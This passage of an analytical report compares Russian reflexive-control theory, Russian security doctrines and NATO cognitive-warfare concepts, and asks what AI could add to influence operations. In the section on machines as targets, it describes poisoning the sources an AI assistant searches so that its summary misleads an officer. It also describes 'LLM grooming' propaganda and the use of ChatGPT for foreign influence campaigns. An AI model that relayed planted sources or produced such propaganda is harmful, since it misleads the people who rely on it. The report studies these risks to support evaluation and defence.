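Russian officers turned the theory into proposals for staff work. Thomas (2019), in *Electrons, Underwater Cables, Satellites, and Creative Thought*, quotes a 2002 article in the Russian *Army Journal* by Stanislav Ermak and Aleksandr Raskin. They discussed passing false information to the enemy and influencing the enemy's decision-making procedure. They also included coercive pressure, which stretches the idea a long way, because a commander who gives in to a threat knows who is making it.

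In the journals, the unit of influence is an "information packet", material that hides a real combat situation or describes one that does not exist. To design one, a staff needs to know how the enemy's intelligence service sees friendly forces and how enemy commanders make decisions with the information they have. Thomas reports that Russian theorists wanted a dedicated force for this work, with its own table of personnel and equipment, to advise commanders on combining reflexive control with their other orders.

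Some of these packets would contain no words. Thomas suggests that Russia could use its inspection satellites, which approach other satellites in orbit, to make an adversary believe that Moscow had discovered what one of the adversary's satellites was for, whether or not this was true. The adversary might then stop relying on that satellite.

Most of these schemes target a few people in command, whereas the Chinese essays on generative AI mostly discuss influencing mass audiences. Pynnöniemi quotes Ladislav Bittman, who wrote in the 1980s that Soviet disinformation could deceive an opponent's leaders or its public, and that each operation was meant to add "another drop of venom" until the accumulated dose killed the patient. An experiment that tests a single choice by one commander would miss this cumulative effect.

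### The official documents

Russian officials have published a lot about information and security, mostly on what foreigners do to Russia. Putin approved the first Information Security Doctrine on 9 September 2000 (Boudarina, 2000, *Doctrine of Informational Security Adopted*). In the West, "information security" usually means protecting computers and data. Wilde and Sherman explain that the Russian government also uses the term for what people read and believe, so undesirable content can count as a breach.

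The Military Doctrine of the same year divides hostile information operations into information-technical ones, which act on equipment and data (for example by hacking a network or jamming a satellite), and information-psychological ones, which act on people. Russian writers put both under "information confrontation" (*informatsionnoe protivoborstvo*), and their categories can be rather odd. Pynnöniemi cites Vladimir Novikov, a professor at a Russian military academy, whose list of information-psychological weapons includes hypnosis, ultrasound and mobile games like Tamagotchi. Much of what Thomas covers under Russian information strategy is about undersea cables, satellites and electronic warfare, so a Russian article on information superiority may have nothing to do with persuasion.

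The official text closest to Lefebvre's theory is the defence ministry's *Conceptual Views* (2011), on the armed forces' activities in the information space. It defines information war as a confrontation between states that includes damaging information systems, "massive brainwashing of the population", and forcing a state to make decisions that suit its opponent. In Lefebvre's theory, however, the opponent makes the decision freely, or at least believes so. The ministry took its definition from a 2009 agreement among members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, so Russia and China share an official definition of information war even though their military theories differ.

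Later documents put more emphasis on threats inside Russia. The 2014 Military Doctrine describes a major war against Russia as less likely, but military dangers as moving into the information space and into the country itself. In December 2016, Putin replaced the 2000 information doctrine. TASS's *Putin approves Russia’s information security doctrine* reports the concern that foreign states were building up the means to attack Russian information infrastructure for military purposes. The new doctrine also accuses foreign intelligence services of using psychological tools to destabilise other countries, with the help of religious, ethnic and human rights organisations.

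The Russian President's *On the National Security Strategy of the Russian Federation* (2021) makes protection from "destructive information and psychological impact" a national interest and names young people as the main target of such influence. Its chapter on information security mentions AI once, as a technology for improving that security. The chapter also mentions developing "forces and means of information confrontation", without giving details. This is about as close as the strategy comes to acknowledging that Russia might use such influence itself.

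The Security Council, which advises the president, is drafting a successor to the 2016 doctrine. According to dev.ua's *Russia considers email, smartphones, and satellite internet to be "security threats"*, its stated purpose is to strengthen Russian sovereignty in the field, much like that of the 2021 strategy. The Robert Lansing Institute's *Russia’s digital sovereignty doctrine* reports that Dmitry Gribkov, an aide to the council's secretary, described Western smartphones, email services and satellite internet as instruments of "destructive information-technical influence" at a conference in 2026. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The kremlin Is Preparing a New Doctrine of Digital Control* (2026) adds that the draft would expand state oversight of AI, but the service is not a neutral source, since Ukraine is at war with Russia. RIA Novosti's *Путин обсудил с членами Совбеза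 угрозы информационной безопасности* (2026) reports that Putin discussed threats to information security with the council on 10 July, but he does not appear to have approved the new doctrine yet.

The defensive tone comes partly from the vocabulary. Pynnöniemi notes that *protivoborstvo* literally means "counter-struggle", so the usual English translation, "information warfare", loses the suggestion that someone else started it. Russian authors also write at length about Western operations and seldom about their own. This habit is old. A 1983 Soviet textbook taught that only imperialist countries waged psychological war, while Soviet agencies were systematically spreading disinformation abroad. The doctrines' defensive language is therefore weak evidence that Russian policy is defensive.

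### Mental war

In March 2021 Andrei Ilnitsky, an adviser to the defence minister, described what he called "mental war" in an interview with the magazine *Arsenal Otechestva*, which *Advisor to Russian Defense Minister Warns of ‘Mental War’* (Shtepa, 2021) quotes at length. He said that classical war destroys an enemy's manpower and cyber war its infrastructure, while mental war destroys a society's self-consciousness and changes its "civilizational basis". In his view, a country can rebuild an army or a power grid but cannot restore its former consciousness, and the damage appears only after at least a generation.

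Ilnitsky presents mental war as something the United States and the West are doing to Russia. He called for a "sovereign internet" and for blocking foreign social networks. His interview appeared while Russian troops were massing near Ukraine, and Shtepa compares it to 2014, when the Kremlin accused the West of aggression while denying its own. Shtepa also argues that there is no continuous Russian civilisation for the West to destroy, since the country's basis changed in 1917 and again in 1991. On Shtepa's reading, the authorities are really fighting Russians who would like to live in a modern society.

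An adviser's magazine interview carries little authority, although the idea has had some influence. Puranen and Kukkola cite a 2022 article in which Ilnitsky warned that weapons of mass destruction aimed at "mental activity" threatened Russia's sovereignty as a great power. Mental war is nearly useless to an evaluator as a specification. If the harm takes a generation to appear, no experiment can detect it in time, and almost any change in young people's opinions could count as proof of the attack.

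### What the military journals say about AI

Most Russian military writing on AI is about machines. Puranen and Kukkola identify seven core assumptions in it, which cover faster command, robots, asymmetric advantages over richer opponents, information superiority, a jump in military power, deterrence and national sovereignty. Persuasion comes up mainly under asymmetry and information superiority. Writers on psychological information warfare expect AI to magnify the large effects that information can already have at little cost. In other writers' accounts of how a war would open, manipulation prepares the way for fairly conventional fighting. A force gains information superiority, partly by manipulating the opponent, uses it to win control of the air, and then sends in ground troops to deal with any remaining resistance.

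Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian writers fit AI into their existing theories of information war, whereas Chinese writers expect it to create a new kind of war. The Russian writers also see AI more as a threat than an opportunity. They worry that it will upset nuclear deterrence, give rivals a way to influence Russian society, or leave Russia dependent on foreign technology. Some of the proposals for protecting the country could also be used to influence people, such as AI-equipped "control centres" that would guard the national information space.

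Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, found Russian military academics "relatively mute" on generative AI in May 2023, two months after PLA writers had begun discussing it. He suspected that a fuller discussion was going on in secret. Defence ministry officials did recognise that AI could influence a society by changing the content, speed and volume of the information it receives.

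Bendett also reports that some Russian military researchers argued a neural network could not copy a commander's thinking, because a lifetime's experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle". If they are right, a machine would also struggle to predict how a particular enemy commander would respond to a false report, as reflexive control requires. They had in mind systems trained on manuals and experts' knowledge, and language models now learn from much more. An evaluator could test this by asking a model to predict a named person's decisions before asking it to influence them.

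Russians also worry about their own AI. RUSI's *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?*, a 2025 commentary from a British defence institute, reports complaints on Russian social media that the domestic models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave worse answers than Western ones. Russian AI tools could also be politically embarrassing, because some relied on foreign technology and gave answers that did not recognise the annexation of Crimea. Russian AI enthusiasts accused Ukraine and its allies of using AI to fake intercepted calls and make deepfakes of officials. These complaints come from online chats rather than generals, but they help explain why Russians see AI as a danger.

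### Foreign chatbots and the "mental sphere"

In March 2026 Russia proposed restricting foreign AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to protect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". In Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026), the analyst Anna Varfolomeeva argues that the proposal extends military thinking. Russian officers write about a "mental sphere" in which people form values and a sense of who they are. On this view, a society that shares values can mobilise in a crisis, so the armed forces have an interest in defending those values. A foreign chatbot that answers millions of questions about history and morality would then be a security problem even if its answers were accurate.

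Varfolomeeva first cites the 2014 Military Doctrine, which treats information activity that undermines patriotic traditions, especially among the young, as a military concern. She then cites 2023 articles in *Military Thought*, the defence ministry's leading journal. In one, three serving officers wrote that cognitive warfare aims to undermine trust in "any social processes, phenomena, and state institutions". Another author wanted military education to build future officers' resistance to such influence. The political leadership sometimes talks in similar terms. In 2024 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said that GigaChat and ChatGPT had different understandings of good and evil.

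The proposal resembles the officers' articles, but this does not show that the articles led to it. Varfolomeeva acknowledges that Russia's policies may come from central coordination or merely from institutions that think alike. However, she imprecisely calls the whole body of writing "doctrine", when only the 2014 document has that status and the articles are military theory. More ordinary explanations for the proposal are also possible. The 2021 strategy already gave priority to Russian information technology, and a government that has annexed Crimea has an obvious reason to dislike chatbots that won't recognise the annexation.

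Restrictions at home need not stop Russian operators from using the same models abroad. Varfolomeeva cites an OpenAI finding that a network linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin military blogging operation, used ChatGPT to write in several languages for foreign audiences. Operators can also try to influence what the models say. RUSI describes "LLM grooming", the mass publication of propaganda in the hope that language models will absorb and repeat it. The practice is associated with the Pravda network of websites. A Russian official who fears foreign chatbots' influence on Russians could easily conclude that Russia should try to get its own material into them.

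### Is this Russia's way of war?

*A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* (2025), published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, makes the strongest claim for the importance of these ideas. It calls cognitive warfare Russia's "way of war, governance, and occupation". It argues that Russia is strong but has goals beyond its strength, and that the Kremlin tries to make up the difference by getting opponents to reason from Russian premises. For example, if Western governments accept that Russia will inevitably win in Ukraine, they may conclude by themselves that further aid is pointless.

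Some of the institute's cases fit Lefebvre's theory well. In March 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. The institute points out that Russia could already hit any target within their range, and concludes that the real purpose was to make Western leaders see aid to Ukraine as riskier.

The institute also argues that Russia mostly wants its opponents to do nothing, which is easier than converting them. An evaluator could miss this kind of influence, as a change to the worked example shows. Suppose the attacker now plans to strike in the north, and genuine warnings would raise the defender's belief in a northern attack from 0.30 to 0.45. The attacker sends so many contradictory reports that the belief stays at 0.30, and the defender keeps guarding the south and loses the north. Surveys before and after the operation would show no change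 in belief, even though the operation decided the battle. To detect the effect, an evaluator would have to compare this defender with one who received the warnings without the contradictory reports.

Yet the institute admits that Russian operations "regularly succeed only partially, fail, and even backfire". Moscow denied the massacre at Bucha in 2022, but the world still condemned the killings, and Western military aid seems to have increased afterward. In 2023 Russia attacked Ukrainian ports to frighten off merchant ships and get the effect of a blockade without mounting one. The attempt failed after Ukraine struck back at the Black Sea Fleet.

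Failure alone does not refute the claim, because armies can rely heavily on methods that work badly. The bigger problem is that the institute defines cognitive warfare so broadly that it is hard to imagine a Russian action that would count against the claim. The institute includes diplomacy, sabotage, nuclear threats and major combat operations among the tools, and allows that effects may appear years later. Spending and fighting are better evidence of priorities. Russia kept building conventional and nuclear weapons while its theorists wrote about information, and by the institute's own figures it had suffered about a million casualties in Ukraine. Puranen and Kukkola report that the war has turned Russian thinking back towards winning large conventional wars, at least for now. Influence is plainly important to the Kremlin, but the evidence that it is the main effort is thin.

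Wilde and Sherman doubt both reflexive control and the people who apply it. They write that the theory encourages "a hubristic faith in one's own ability to control events" and a suspicion that the enemy has the same power. Many Russians believe that Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences in space was a masterpiece of reflexive control that tricked the Soviet Union into spending money it could not afford. With hindsight, almost any expensive mistake can look like an enemy's plan. The KGB's record was less impressive. In the 1970s it ran at least twenty operations against the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn and wasted most of the effort. Wilde and Sherman also find no single Russian doctrine of information warfare under Putin. Military intelligence, the foreign intelligence service and the domestic security service each have units for influence work, and their operations overlap without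 much coordination. The Kremlin has also used private firms, such as the Social Design Agency.

Wilde and Sherman think the effort is best understood as protecting the regime, which believes that foreign plots lie behind domestic protest. *Russian Information Warfare*, a study by two Iranian scholars, goes further and interprets Russian campaigns as a defensive "counter-narrative", citing the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like aggression to the other. But the study analyses how official texts and other documents interpret and justify these activities. This is a good way to learn how Moscow explains itself, but not to check whether the explanation is true. Wilde and Sherman's version is more convincing because it allows for sincere fear and offensive action together. They expect methods that Russia first uses against its own opposition to turn up abroad later, as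 happened with Yevgeny Prigozhin's "troll farm", the Internet Research Agency.

Lefebvre's ideas seem to have little to do with why some Russian operations have worked. According to RUSI, the Wagner Group weakened French influence in Africa largely by working with local media and influencers whom people already followed. Russia has few such partners among the major media of Europe and North America. RUSI questions whether Russian operations decided the 2016 American election or the 2024 Romanian one, and adds that Western media coverage makes Russia look more powerful than it is. A language model could write better posts for these campaigns, but in Africa the scarce resource was trusted people to share them.

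## NATO texts: information operations and cognitive warfare

NATO publishes much of its approved doctrine on influence, so outsiders can find out what it permits far more easily than they can for China or Russia. The official standing of NATO's newer writing on cognitive warfare is less clear, because some comes from Allied Command Transformation and some from research bodies that don't speak for NATO. The public knows the most important text, the Cognitive Warfare Concept, mainly through articles by people who worked on it.

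### What approved doctrine allows

*Allied Joint Doctrine* is the top volume in the series, and NATO lists six "keystone" volumes beneath it. Five cover intelligence, operations, logistics, planning and communication systems. The sixth covers strategic communications. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Strategic Communications (AJP-10)* (2023), this function is meant to ensure that everyone who plans a NATO activity considers how it will inform and influence audiences. The volume on information operations falls under strategic communications.

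NATO has moved its PsyOps doctrine from operations to strategic communications, Tanna Krewson and Peter Clarke report in Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026). The earlier *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations* (2014) was numbered AJP-3.10.1, which put it under operations. Krewson was the architect of the Cognitive Warfare Concept, and Clarke was a primary author of the strategic communications doctrine. They report that the move met resistance and that the new PsyOps volume is the first in its family to cite the Cognitive Warfare Concept by name.

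None of this doctrine limits NATO to defence. The main restriction is that someone must approve the audience. PsyOps units may address any "approved" audience, and information operations can target adversaries, potential adversaries and other parties approved by the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body. A potential adversary need not be at war with anyone. The UK Ministry of Defence (2023) likewise describes information operations as relevant "throughout the continuum of competition", which includes peacetime.

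American doctrine has treated foreign and domestic audiences differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD “Clarifies” Doctrine on Psychological Operations* quotes a 2010 manual, since replaced, on using the force's activities to "influence foreign targets". At home, PsyOps troops could, if authorised, help inform the public during disasters and crises.

The United States entered 2026 without a settled definition of cognitive warfare. Congress gave the Secretary of War until 31 March 2026 to define the term, relate it to existing doctrine and say who was responsible for it, according to Cleveland, Brookes and Maxwell (2026), three retired American officers. A congressional committee had complained that the Pentagon often conflated cognitive warfare with information operations, cyberwarfare and influence operations. The Senate Armed Services Committee also concluded that the Pentagon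 lacked strategic clarity and operational capabilities in this area, according to Small Wars Journal.

The three officers recommend building the American definition on the NATO chief scientist's 2025 report, *Cognitive Warfare*. They think it supports treating cognition as a domain alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. That reads too much into the report, which acknowledges that NATO does not recognise cognition as a separate domain. Congress asked the Pentagon to assess the value of "narrative intelligence", meaning intelligence about the story an adversary is trying to build. Two of the three officers run a centre devoted to it, so they have a stake in the Pentagon's answer.

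### The Cognitive Warfare Concept

The Innovation Hub of NATO's Allied Command Transformation began exploring cognitive warfare in 2020 and suggested that NATO consider a new "Human Domain". The command then planned an exploratory concept for early 2023 and a final one by summer 2024, but it was still developing the concept in July 2024. By late 2025 the command's head, Admiral Pierre Vandier, was writing about how to put the concept into practice (*The Battle for Minds*, 2025). In September 2026, Krewson and Clarke called the concept "recently approved" and cited it as a 2025 document. Approval therefore probably came in 2025, though none of these accounts gives an exact date.

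The definition of NATO's cognitive warfare concept is public, as are its central idea (that the alliance must "seize the initiative" in the cognitive dimension) and a good deal of commentary. The exploratory version defined cognitive warfare as "activities" to affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting cognition. The final version calls it "the fight for cognitive superiority" and treats the activities as ways of waging that fight. NATO Allied Command Transformation more bluntly calls cognitive warfare "the fight itself", not a means of fighting.

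Krewson and Clarke distinguish these terms using the example of a campaign to break enemy soldiers' will. An army drops leaflets to convince the soldiers that their commanders have abandoned them, and bombards their position to make the abandonment feel real. The messages are propaganda, and a PsyOps unit writes and delivers them. The information operations staff decide that the effect is worth pursuing and arrange the bombardment to support it. Strategic communications doctrine governs whether to do any of this. In their account, cognitive warfare is the contest over the soldiers' minds, and all these activities are tools used in it.

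The defence blog 360isr, in *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, objects that nobody can assign a unit to conduct "the fight itself", budget for it or assess the results. Clarke had compared cognitive warfare with electronic warfare, but 360isr points out that NATO defines electronic warfare as a military *action*, so a unit that jams a radar is conducting electronic warfare. Clarke replied that the blog had relied on an early version that NATO later rewrote extensively, and that the Military Committee had endorsed the final version. The blog then asked for the current text to be made public.

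Clarke is right about the wording, but the practical objection still holds. An evaluator can measure whether a leaflet, a chatbot or a false report changed someone's decision. To measure "the fight", the evaluator has to choose particular activities and effects, and so returns to the definition NATO abandoned.

### Cognitive superiority and the House Model

Cognitive superiority, the goal of cognitive warfare, comes from the 2021 Warfighting Capstone Concept, where it is one of five priorities for developing NATO's forces. It originally meant understanding the operating environment and potential adversaries in relation to NATO's own capabilities and objectives, so that commanders could "anticipate, think, decide and act" better. A commander with better intelligence could achieve it without persuading anybody, and "Influence and Power Projection" was a separate priority. NATO spending on cognitive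 superiority could therefore go to sensors and decision aids, so it would be wrong to count all of it as demand for persuasion.

The chief scientist's report draws on 20 research activities related to cognitive warfare, involving more than 200 experts from 26 NATO and partner countries. It organises the subject with the House Model, a diagram of a house. The top of the house shows the goal of cognitive warfare, which is to exploit cognition to disrupt, undermine, influence or modify human decisions. The four bars and three pillars below it each represent an area that researchers need to understand, and legal and ethical frameworks form the foundation.

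| Part of the house | Knowledge area | What researchers need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Bar | Situational awareness and sensemaking | What helps or stops people making sense of ambiguous events |
| Bar | Cognitive effects | How someone might distort, distract or degrade an audience's thinking |
| Bar | Modus operandi | Adversaries' methods, how they synchronise them, and where to intervene |
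| Bar | Technology enablers and force multipliers | What AI, big data, neurobiology and biotechnology make possible |
| Pillar | Cognitive neuroscience | How the brain reasons and decides |
| Pillar | Cognitive and behavioural science | Emotion, trust, communication and social interaction |
| Pillar | Social and cultural science | How institutions, culture and economics shape behaviour |

AI appears by name in only one of the model's seven areas, alongside biotechnology. The model is a research agenda that doesn't rank the areas by importance or provide a way to measure effects. The report presents it as useful to both attackers and defenders (the "red" and "blue" teams). For example, knowing what makes a tired officer trust a false report could help someone protect the officer or write a more convincing false report.

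The report also sets out three functions. The first is to degrade adversaries' ability to influence people, for instance by exposing a network of fake accounts. The second is to improve human and technological cognition, perhaps with a better decision aid. The third is to withstand attacks and recover from them, as a headquarters does when it keeps working after receiving false reports. All three could serve a defensive policy, although degrading an adversary's capability may involve acting first.

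### Defence or offence?

In the foreword, the chief scientist, Steen Søndergaard, urges investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare" and mentions the need to "predict, manipulate and make sense of adversary behaviour". A few pages later, the report describes its studies as taking "a purely defensive posture". Both can be true, because an alliance can study defence and also want to attack. But the report also lists information operations, one of NATO's own staff functions, among the tools for conducting cognitive warfare. Fourteen of the 20 research activities are closed to the public, so outsiders cannot check whether they are all defensive. One current activity is titled "NATO Full Spectrum Cognitive Warfare", which sounds broader than defence, though a title is weak evidence.

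People around the concept are more open about offence. Vandier asks whether NATO can "shape the perceived battlespace of our adversaries". In a newsletter from NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), Krewson wants the alliance to target adversary audiences where its legal and ethical principles allow. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, Giordano (2026) goes further and writes about using AI and neurotechnology to disrupt an adversary's sensemaking and steer how groups behave. Giordano directs a centre at the US National Defense University but writes in a personal capacity.

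Doctrine already lets PsyOps influence adversaries, so the argument is over who should act first and how often. Krewson and Clarke complain that NATO staffs read their doctrine as an instruction to rebut stories after an opponent has chosen the subject and the timing. They want "persistent narrative offense". They write that every action below the threshold of armed conflict now needs the kind of consensus that NATO requires in a crisis. They propose standing authority to act within political limits agreed beforehand, like the authority NATO pilots have to intercept aircraft over the Baltic.

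Their main example compares two Russian poisonings in Britain. After the murder of Alexander Litvinenko in 2006, the British government took nearly a decade to release its intelligence, and no coalition formed. After the attack on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, it published intelligence identifying Russian military intelligence as the culprit, and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers. The comparison suggests that faster release helps build a coalition, but there are other explanations. The Salisbury attackers used a military nerve agent, and Russia had annexed Crimea by 2018, so allies might have reacted strongly even to a slower release.

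Krewson and Clarke also propose rules that would in some ways be stricter than the published definition of PsyOps, which does not mention truthfulness. Civilian institutions in each country would run a "Sovereign Shield" to protect their own public, while NATO would collectively run an "Alliance Sword" against adversaries. The Sword would mostly use true information under NATO's name. NATO could deceive only military opponents, never its members' publics or press.

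These rules leave two gaps. NATO would not pose as someone else to audiences "entitled to our name", but the authors do not say which foreign audiences are entitled to it. The second gap is that truthful messages can still manipulate. Krewson argues elsewhere that adversaries exploit people's sense of identity and belonging, and can do so with accurate information about a real grievance. NATO could do the same to a foreign public without lying. A test that only checks whether an AI model writes falsehoods would miss this kind of manipulation, whichever side used the model.

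The authors call the evidence for influence operations "thin" and concede that releasing intelligence before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine did not prevent it. They would rather judge their offensive by the resources an authoritarian government has to devote to policing its own information space. That is a lower standard than changing minds, and opinion surveys would be the wrong way to measure it.

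NATO also has limited capacity for strategic communications. Krewson and Clarke report that member nations have not met most of the agreed requirements, and that the alliance has no shared career path for specialists. The expertise is in national units such as the British Army's 77th Brigade. Individual members can mount influence operations under their own rules, and some have run covert ones.

### Machines as targets

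NATO writers also count AI systems among the targets of cognitive warfare. Krewson (2025), in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, defines cognitive warfare as targeting "human and machine cognition". Machine cognition here means the processing done by AI systems that people rely on. An illustration in the chief scientist's report also shows artificial cognition as a possible target, alongside soldiers and civilians.

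Suppose an officer asks an AI assistant to summarise two hundred reports about a port. An opponent has planted a few false reports in the sources the assistant searches. The summary describes the port as closed, so the officer sends a convoy elsewhere. Training in spotting disinformation would not have helped much, because the officer never saw the false reports. This is reflexive control through a machine, because the opponent supplied the premise from which the officer freely drew a conclusion.

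An evaluator only needs to measure how far the planted reports changed the assistant's summary (as tests of models' resistance to planted sources are meant to do) and whether readers of the summary then decided differently. These measurements don't depend on whether a model believes anything, so the evaluator can use them even though "cognition" is a loose word for what happens inside the assistant.

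Krewson and Clarke would assign operations that act on machines to the cyber staff, and operations that use the same networks to reach people to the information operations staff. Planting false reports for an AI assistant, as in this example, does both. If each staff assumes the other is responsible, neither will defend the officer.

Errors by a language model can mislead a headquarters even without enemy interference. The newsletter summarises a study by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which tested language models on about 1,000 texts each in English, Lithuanian and Russian. The models classified each text by its tone and by whether it supported, opposed or was neutral towards Ukraine, Russia, NATO, the United States or China. They did best in English and worst in Russian, where about one classification in three may be wrong.

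In a hypothetical set of 1,000 Russian posts, 100 support NATO. A model mislabels a third of the posts in each category, and its mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong labels. It correctly labels about 67 of the supportive posts, but also labels 150 of the other 900 as supportive. The staff therefore see about 217 posts labeled supportive, more than twice the true number. If they chose their audiences from this count, they would send many messages to the wrong people. The best model overall in the study was Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024, so newer ones may do better.

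### Timing messages by the body

In one scenario, Krewson imagines a hostile actor with access to a person's smartwatch data, including heart rate, stress and sleep. The actor waits for signs that the person's self-control is low, perhaps after a quarrel or during late-night scrolling, and then sends an emotionally charged message. Cognitive targeting already includes choosing when to send a message, but this data would let the actor time it to within minutes.

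Krewson presents this as a possible future that "could well be tomorrow". The actor would need to get the data almost immediately, infer the wearer's mood from it, and deliver a message within minutes. The inference could be wrong, since a racing heart may only mean that the wearer has climbed the stairs. The message would also have to work better at that moment than at another time, and Krewson cites no experiment showing that it would. To test this, researchers would have to send the same messages at random times and at the supposedly vulnerable ones, and compare the results. Until someone does, the scenario is better evidence of a NATO specialist's concerns than of an existing capability.

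Krewson supports the wider argument by claiming that only 2 to 15 per cent of human thinking is logical, while the other 85 to 90 per cent is driven by emotion, instinct and unconscious processes. She concedes that the statistics are debated, but they are also inconsistent, since 2 per cent logical thinking would leave 98 per cent for everything else. It is also unclear what anyone would count to get a percentage of thinking. The works she cites, by Kahneman and by Evans and Stanovich, distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, which is a different division from emotion and logic. Fast thinking can be correct, as when a chess master instantly recognises a good move.

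The figure is also hard to reconcile with the concept of cognitive warfare. Allied Command Transformation describes cognitive warfare as focused on "attacking and degrading rationality", which would achieve little if people used as little rationality as the figure implies. Evaluators should give the figure no weight.

### Has NATO stretched the concept too far?

In 2024, Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal of Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg accused NATO's exploratory concept of cognitive warfare of "conceptual stretching", political scientists' name for what happens when a term covers more and more cases by losing its distinctive features. They argued that the concept's boundaries blur with hybrid threats, foreign information manipulation and traditional information warfare, which makes it hard to study empirically, as ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by design* reports. The term has also spread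 beyond military writing. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* mentions an article on cognitive warfare and religion in the journal *Pastoral Psychology*.

Deppe and Schaal criticised a superseded draft, as Clarke told 360isr, but the final definition does not look any narrower. Krewson writes that cognitive warfare can take place in any domain, by any means and at any stage of competition.

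Krewson and Clarke better explain how hybrid and cognitive warfare differ. They say that "hybrid" describes how an attacker combines instruments, while "cognitive" describes the attacker's aim. Using hackers, proxies and economic pressure to shut down a power network is a hybrid attack. It is also cognitive if the attacker's main aim is to destroy public confidence in the government. Similarly, an army that destroys a bridge to cut a supply route is fighting an ordinary battle, but if it destroys the bridge because of what the loss will mean to the population, the battle is cognitive.

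This separates the two ideas, but it makes the classification depend on the attacker's intention, which outsiders rarely know. Deppe and Schaal's complaint about empirical study therefore still holds. Krewson partly concedes the point in the newsletter, where she calls for a formal taxonomy because allied discussions often confuse the fight with the approaches, tactics and tools used in it.

A 2026 paper from NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn offers another reply. In *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare*, Fedir Korobeynikov, Andrii Davydiuk and Volodymyr Mokhor try to specify exactly what is under attack. ComplexDiscovery lists the five things they think hold an organisation together:

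- shared standards for what counts as true;
- a shared ranking of values;
- a sense of who belongs;
- trust in institutions, leaders and procedures;
- a common picture of the future.

Damage to one can spread to the others. If people stop trusting a source, they may begin to question the values it defended. The paper calls the resulting breakdown "cognitive decoherence", in which the parts of an organisation still function but no longer work together. A ministry's departments might still produce their reports on time but no longer agree on what counts as a threat.

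This is more specific than "the fight for cognitive superiority", and in principle researchers could measure trust or agreement before and after an attack. But the model has no metrics yet, as its authors acknowledge, and it rests on existing literature rather than field research. They also argue that such attacks are invisible by design, because people experience the new doubts and values as their own. This is probably partly true. Krewson reports that at a NATO simulation in 2023, most national representatives said their countries needed to address cognitive warfare, but very few felt personally vulnerable to it. However, people who change their minds for good reasons also experience their new views as their own, so the experience can't show whether an attack caused the change. Ilnitsky's mental war has the same problem. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to compare people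 exposed to the suspected attack with similar people who were not.

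## Which AI capabilities each body of texts values

Chinese, Russian and NATO authors all want to affect how an opponent decides. They differ over whose decisions matter most and how to influence those people, so they also differ over how an AI model could help. The table compares what they write on five questions. Checking whether anyone has bought these capabilities requires procurement records.

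| Question | China | Russia | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the target? | Mostly whole populations; leaders and commanders in the theory | Commanders and leaders in reflexive control; whole societies in "mental war" | Any approved audience; on the defensive side, its own commanders, publics and AI systems |
| What should change? | Beliefs, trust in government, will to resist | The premises behind a decision | Behaviour, by way of will and understanding |
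| Over what time? | Weeks for a bot's conversations, a generation for values | One battle or crisis for a deception, a generation for mental war | Continuously, from peacetime through combat |
| By what mechanism? | Volume, imitation of ordinary people, tailored messages | False or selected premises; contradictory reports that delay a decision | Words and actions that fit one story; exposure of hostile campaigns |
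| What should AI add? | Cheap and believable accounts, profiles, tailoring | Faster command; more speed and volume in information attacks | Detection, faster understanding of events, audience analysis |

How often a model can fail and still be useful depends on the method of influence. Suppose a network of automated accounts talks to 100,000 people and changes the minds of 1 per cent (the numbers are invented). That is 1,000 people, which could matter in a close election. But a false report with a 1 per cent chance of changing one general's decision is nearly worthless, and a failed attempt may give the plan away. A cheap, fluent and only slightly persuasive model would therefore suit the bot campaigns described in the Chinese essays quite well, while reflexive control needs a model that judges a particular person correctly.

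The Chinese approach also depends on who seems to be speaking. Beauchamp-Mustafaga says the main advance from generative AI is "in the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". An account that passes for a neighbour can repeat quite ordinary arguments. PLA researchers have a practical reason to care about this. According to a RAND study quoted by The Washington Times (2023), they routinely complain of a shortage of staff who speak foreign languages well and understand other cultures.

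NATO's column combines its approved doctrine, which is mainly about influencing other people, with its research on cognitive warfare, which is mainly about protecting its own decisions. When it tries to influence people, NATO counts as an audience anyone whose interpretation of events could affect the result it wants. Its staffs sort audiences into publics, stakeholders and actors, and grade their attitudes from friendly to hostile. They also use a model of behaviour that covers capability and opportunity as well as motivation. For example, if enemy soldiers already want to desert but know no safe route, a map might achieve much more than a more moving leaflet.

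### What the three have in common

All three bodies of writing call for influence to begin before the fighting. Naganuma found that in the *PLA Daily*, the ideal result of cognitive domain operations is an opponent who submits without a battle, or after a small one. Russian journal authors want information superiority in the first phase of a war or earlier. NATO expects its information operations staff to start work before combat begins and continue after it ends.

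All three also value fast decisions. Chinese writers want commanders to get through the OODA loop faster than their opponents, and Russian writers expect AI to speed up command. NATO Allied Command Transformation presents its AI prototypes partly as a way to decide sooner. One of them, a digital assistant called AI FELIX, takes over repetitive staff work. A staff that decides quickly gives an opponent less time to sow doubt, but it also has less time to check whether a report is false.

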